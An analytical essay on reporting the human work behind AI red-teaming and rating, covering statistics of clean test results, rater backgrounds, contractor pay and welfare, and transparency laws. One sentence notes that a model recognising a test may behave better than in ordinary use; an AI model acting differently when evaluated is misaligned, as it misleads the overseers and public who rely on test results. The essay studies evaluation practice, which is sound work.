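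To estimate the work that the logs leave out, the researchers could pay some contractors to keep a private timer or a diary for a few weeks. If this suggested another 2,500 hours in this example, the researchers should report them separately, alongside the 84%, because the developer could already disclose the logged hours but would first have to find a way to measure the others.

Laboratory staff and outside experts would need a similar approach, since many of them don't use a timer. The researchers could ask a random sample of staff, on randomly chosen days, what they worked on and for how long. That would also replace the guess of 5% with a measured share.

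With results from enough projects, the researchers could look for a public measure that tracks the hours recorded in private logs, as badge-marked comments did on Reddit. The number of human-run tests in a card or the length of the testing period might work. If neither tracked the hours, outsiders would still need the logs for every new model.

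## What would fuller reporting gain, and what would it cost?

Fuller reporting could serve both the readers of a system card and the people who did the work. Readers need to know how thorough the testing was, which depends on how many people took part, for how long and with what skill. The people who did the work may care more about pay, support and credit, and about unpaid hours that make no difference to a test result.

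### What a clean result proves

The longer testers search without finding a flaw, the rarer any remaining flaw is likely to be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to fixed lists of test requests. A list of 520 requests, the size of one widely used set, would almost certainly catch a failure that occurs once in a hundred requests, but would have a 59% chance of missing one that occurs once in a thousand. The amount of testing therefore matters most for rare but disastrous failures, such as giving real help with a biological weapon.

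These figures assume that each request is a separate trial. That suits a fixed list of requests better than a human attacker, who learns from each reply. Kaur counts an expert's hundred connected attempts as one trial. Suppose 20 testers make 100 attempts each and find nothing. If we count 2,000 separate trials, the failure rate is at most about 0.15%. If we count 20 trials, one per tester, a similar tester could still succeed up to 14% of the time. At that rate, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 20 new attackers would find a flaw. If the original testers shared tips, their work was not independent, and even 20 is too high a count.

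Skill matters as well as numbers. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign gets something harmful out of an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so with an acceptable one. After $n$ separate campaigns that find nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe become

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

In one of Kaur's illustrations, $q_1$ is 90% and $q_0$ is 10%. For a reader who began with even odds, one clean campaign by such an expert cuts the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. Suppose novices succeed against only 20% of unsafe models, with $q_0$ still at 10%. One clean campaign by a novice cuts the chance from 50% to 47%, and it takes 19 such campaigns to match one by the expert. If every campaign lasted 20 hours, the novices would need 380 hours to provide as much evidence as the expert did in 20, so a card that gave only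 the hours would make the novices' test look far more thorough.

Developers could measure testers' skill directly by having the same testers attack a model known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often testers succeed against them. These results would still leave some uncertainty, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use.

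Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, proposes a reporting form with 22 entries for each type of harm. The entries include the number of separate trials and the success rate against a known unsafe model, but not testers' hours or qualifications. Most developers report far less than this. In a preliminary review of nine public documents, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

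Readers would also benefit from knowing who rated a model's answers, because different mixes of raters can train a model differently even when the number of raters and their hours are the same. Suppose 80% of one group of raters prefer a blunt refusal to a gentle one, but only 30% of another group do. If nine in ten raters come from the first group, 75% of the choices favour bluntness, and the reward model learns to score blunt refusals higher. If nine in ten come from the second group, only 35% of the choices favour bluntness, and the developer ends up training the model to be gentle.

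Red teamers' backgrounds matter for a similar reason. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites research showing that most employees who do red teaming have limited expertise in areas such as language, law and history, and adds that most testing is in English. Such a team could search for months and still miss a threat that a Tamil speaker would recognise.

### What workers would gain

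Published rates would let a contractor see whether $45 an hour is normal for the work. Li and colleagues suggest that Reddit's moderators could use the dollar value of their labour to ask for more say in how the site is run, including its content policies. They thought Reddit was unlikely to replace the volunteers altogether with paid moderators, because the volunteers know their communities so well. Contractors at a data vendor are easier to replace, so a published figure might not help them much without a union or a legal right to back it up.

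Figures on testers' exposure could improve their care. Ten hours of counselling a month might be plenty for 20 testers who work with violent material, but not for 2,000. Without knowing how many testers there are, outsiders can't judge whether a developer's promise of support is adequate.

Credit can be private. After a model's release, the vendor could send each contractor a certificate stating their hours and type of work. Contractors could show it to future employers, or keep it to themselves if they had spent months writing abusive prompts and didn't want that known.

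### The nursing classification

Nurses have already had a version of this argument. *Classifying Nursing Work*, by Bowker, Star and Spasser, describes how little of nurses' work survived in hospital records. Accountants often included nursing in the price of the room. Some hospitals removed nurses' notes from patients' files after discharge and destroyed them once the legal time limit had passed.

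Researchers in Iowa responded with the Nursing Interventions Classification, originally a list of 336 treatments that nurses carry out, each with a name and a definition. "Cough enhancement", for example, covers activities that help a patient breathe. With such entries in hospital computers, nurses could show managers what they did, and researchers could compare results between hospitals. Bowker and colleagues quote John King's phrase that "numbers beats no numbers every time", even when the numbers are flawed.

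But a manager could use the same entries to break the job up and give the parts that looked unskilled to lower-paid workers. Bowker and colleagues present this as a danger and write that the downsides of visibility were still uncertain, so their article isn't evidence that it happened. Because of this risk, the designers deliberately kept the list vague by defining the treatments but not every small step, which left nurses some freedom in how they worked.

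Keeping the record also took work. Nurses at one test site complained that the new system turned them from experts into novices. The designers suspected that nurses sometimes chose an entry already on the screen when they should have searched for a better one. A record made this way can look precise and still be wrong. It can also make anything without an entry harder to defend. Bowker and colleagues point out that people need records to show that something is missing from the records.

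AI contractors already face the kind of control that worried the nurses, for example when managers keep cutting the time limit for each task. If vendors had to publish the average time per task, a client could ask slower vendors why their workers took so long. The total hours for a whole round of testing would be much less useful for applying that pressure. Following the nurses' example, testers could report 300 hours of attacks on a model's biological safeguards without accounting for each attempt.

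### Harassment, security and trade secrets

Li and colleagues recommend team totals for Reddit too. Their example is a public notice that a forum's moderators worked 18 hours in the past week. Such a notice would give the team credit for its work, with less risk of the surveillance and harassment the researchers warn about, because an angry user couldn't use it to find out who had banned him.

AI testers might face more dangerous people than moderators do. Criminals could threaten or bribe a tester who they knew could get weapons advice out of a model, and extremist groups might target a tester who studies them. Leaving out names may not be enough. If a card lists one virologist from a small country as a tester, other virologists there could probably guess who it was. A range such as "five to ten biologists" would protect people better, and readers would lose very little information.

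A breakdown of hours by speciality would show competitors what expertise a developer was buying, but they would learn much less from a single total for a model already on sale. That total might reveal that the developer had cut its testing, though readers have good reason to want to know that.

Publishing hours could also encourage developers to inflate the total by hiring novices or having experts repeat attacks that stopped working long ago. Reporting the number of separate campaigns and the testers' success against a known unsafe model would make this easier to detect.

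### What current rules require

AI safety rules mostly concern who evaluated a model and what they found. Labour rules come closer to covering hours and pay, but they don't connect the work to a particular model.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Information about the people or their work |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, in use | Resources given to evaluators, and why the developer chose outside ones |
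| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Independent audits of large developers |
| White House accord | Voluntary, auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Outside auditors |
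| EU Platform Work Directive | Deadline for national laws was 2 December 2026 | Number of workers, average hours and income |
| ILO Convention 193 | Adopted in June 2026, not in force | Workers' access to pay information and their own data |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement on 2 August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Act's code of practice as a voluntary tool to help companies comply, and most of the relevant developers have signed it.

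Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), developers send a full report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. The report must describe the access and other resources that evaluators had. The public gets only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Developers can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

The code is quite specific about evaluators' skill and time. It suggests qualifications such as a PhD or three years of relevant work, and gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. SecureBio had 15 business days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and submitting its final report. That doesn't show a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and SecureBio may have designed its tests earlier. For the number of evaluators, the code requires only "adequate staffing",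 and developers may rely on an outside evaluator's own assurance that it meets this requirement. The rules on documentation and evaluation teams don't require figures for headcount, hours or pay.

California's law is aimed more at the public. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and large developers must include the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with disclosure to regulators in the EU. "Extent" could mean hours, but a sentence naming the organisation and its task would probably be enough.

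New York will require an identical report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that a system card containing the required information will count as compliance. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the report if they justify the cuts and keep records of them.

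Neither state requires an outside auditor to check these reports. An earlier version of California's bill would have required annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the final law for lacking strong outside verification, quoting the line "transparency alone is insufficient" from a report on AI policy in California. New York's legislators also dropped audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

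Illinois went further, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Nationally, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could check testers' hours if instructed to, but nothing announced so far suggests that they will be.

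The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) comes closest to requiring the missing numbers. Platforms must tell national authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through them, along with their average weekly hours and income. The deadline for putting this into national law passed days ago, so it's too early to say which data vendors the reporting rules will cover. Any figures reported would cover a whole platform and would not appear in a system card.

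The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, has adopted a treaty that reaches beyond Europe, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026). It covers online work, self-employed people and subcontractors. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work. According to People Matters, Amanda Brown, who helped negotiate it on the workers' side, said it includes people who label AI training data.

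Countries that ratify the convention must make platforms give workers clear information about their pay and warn them about automated monitoring before they start. Workers must also be able to request the personal data a platform holds on them. A contractor's time log would probably qualify, which could help people who have lost access to their accounts. Governments must protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and the convention doesn't oblige platforms to publish anyone's hours.

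It takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it, so the earliest date is June 2027. The US government voted against it, and Britain, India and Canada were among the 14 governments that abstained, according to Bot Populi. A country that ratified it could still apply it to an American vendor's contractors working there. It doesn't cover laboratory staff with ordinary jobs, although software often manages employees as well. In an OECD survey cited in Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights*, 90% of US managers worked at firms that used at least one such tool.

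### Totals, audits and workers' own logs

A useful public statement could be short. A card might report that 12 biologists ran 30 separate campaigns over 900 hours, that nine of the 12 found the flaw in a deliberately unsafe model, and that the biologists were paid for failed attempts. The statement would reveal no names, prompts or clients. Readers could use it to judge how much weight to give a test that found no problems, but they would have to trust the developer's numbers.

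A confidential audit would reduce the need for trust. The auditor could compare the 900 hours with the vendor's time records, look at a sample of contracts, and publish only whether the statement was accurate, so vendors and developers could keep their secrets. But the auditor might be lenient with a developer that was paying for the audit, and any work contractors had done with the timer off would be missing from the vendor's records.

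Workers could record that time in their own logs. Li and colleagues recommend tools that collect workers' data with strict privacy protection and let workers study their own working time. AI contractors also don't know which model they worked on, so the vendor could give each project a random code, and the developer could tell the auditor which model the code belonged to. Contractors could then report their hours under the code without learning or revealing the client's name.

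Workers' logs would take more effort to collect than the other two, and contractors might reasonably expect payment for keeping them. Audited totals would probably be enough for judging a model's safety. The logs would be most useful in disputes over unpaid time, where the vendor's records are least reliable.
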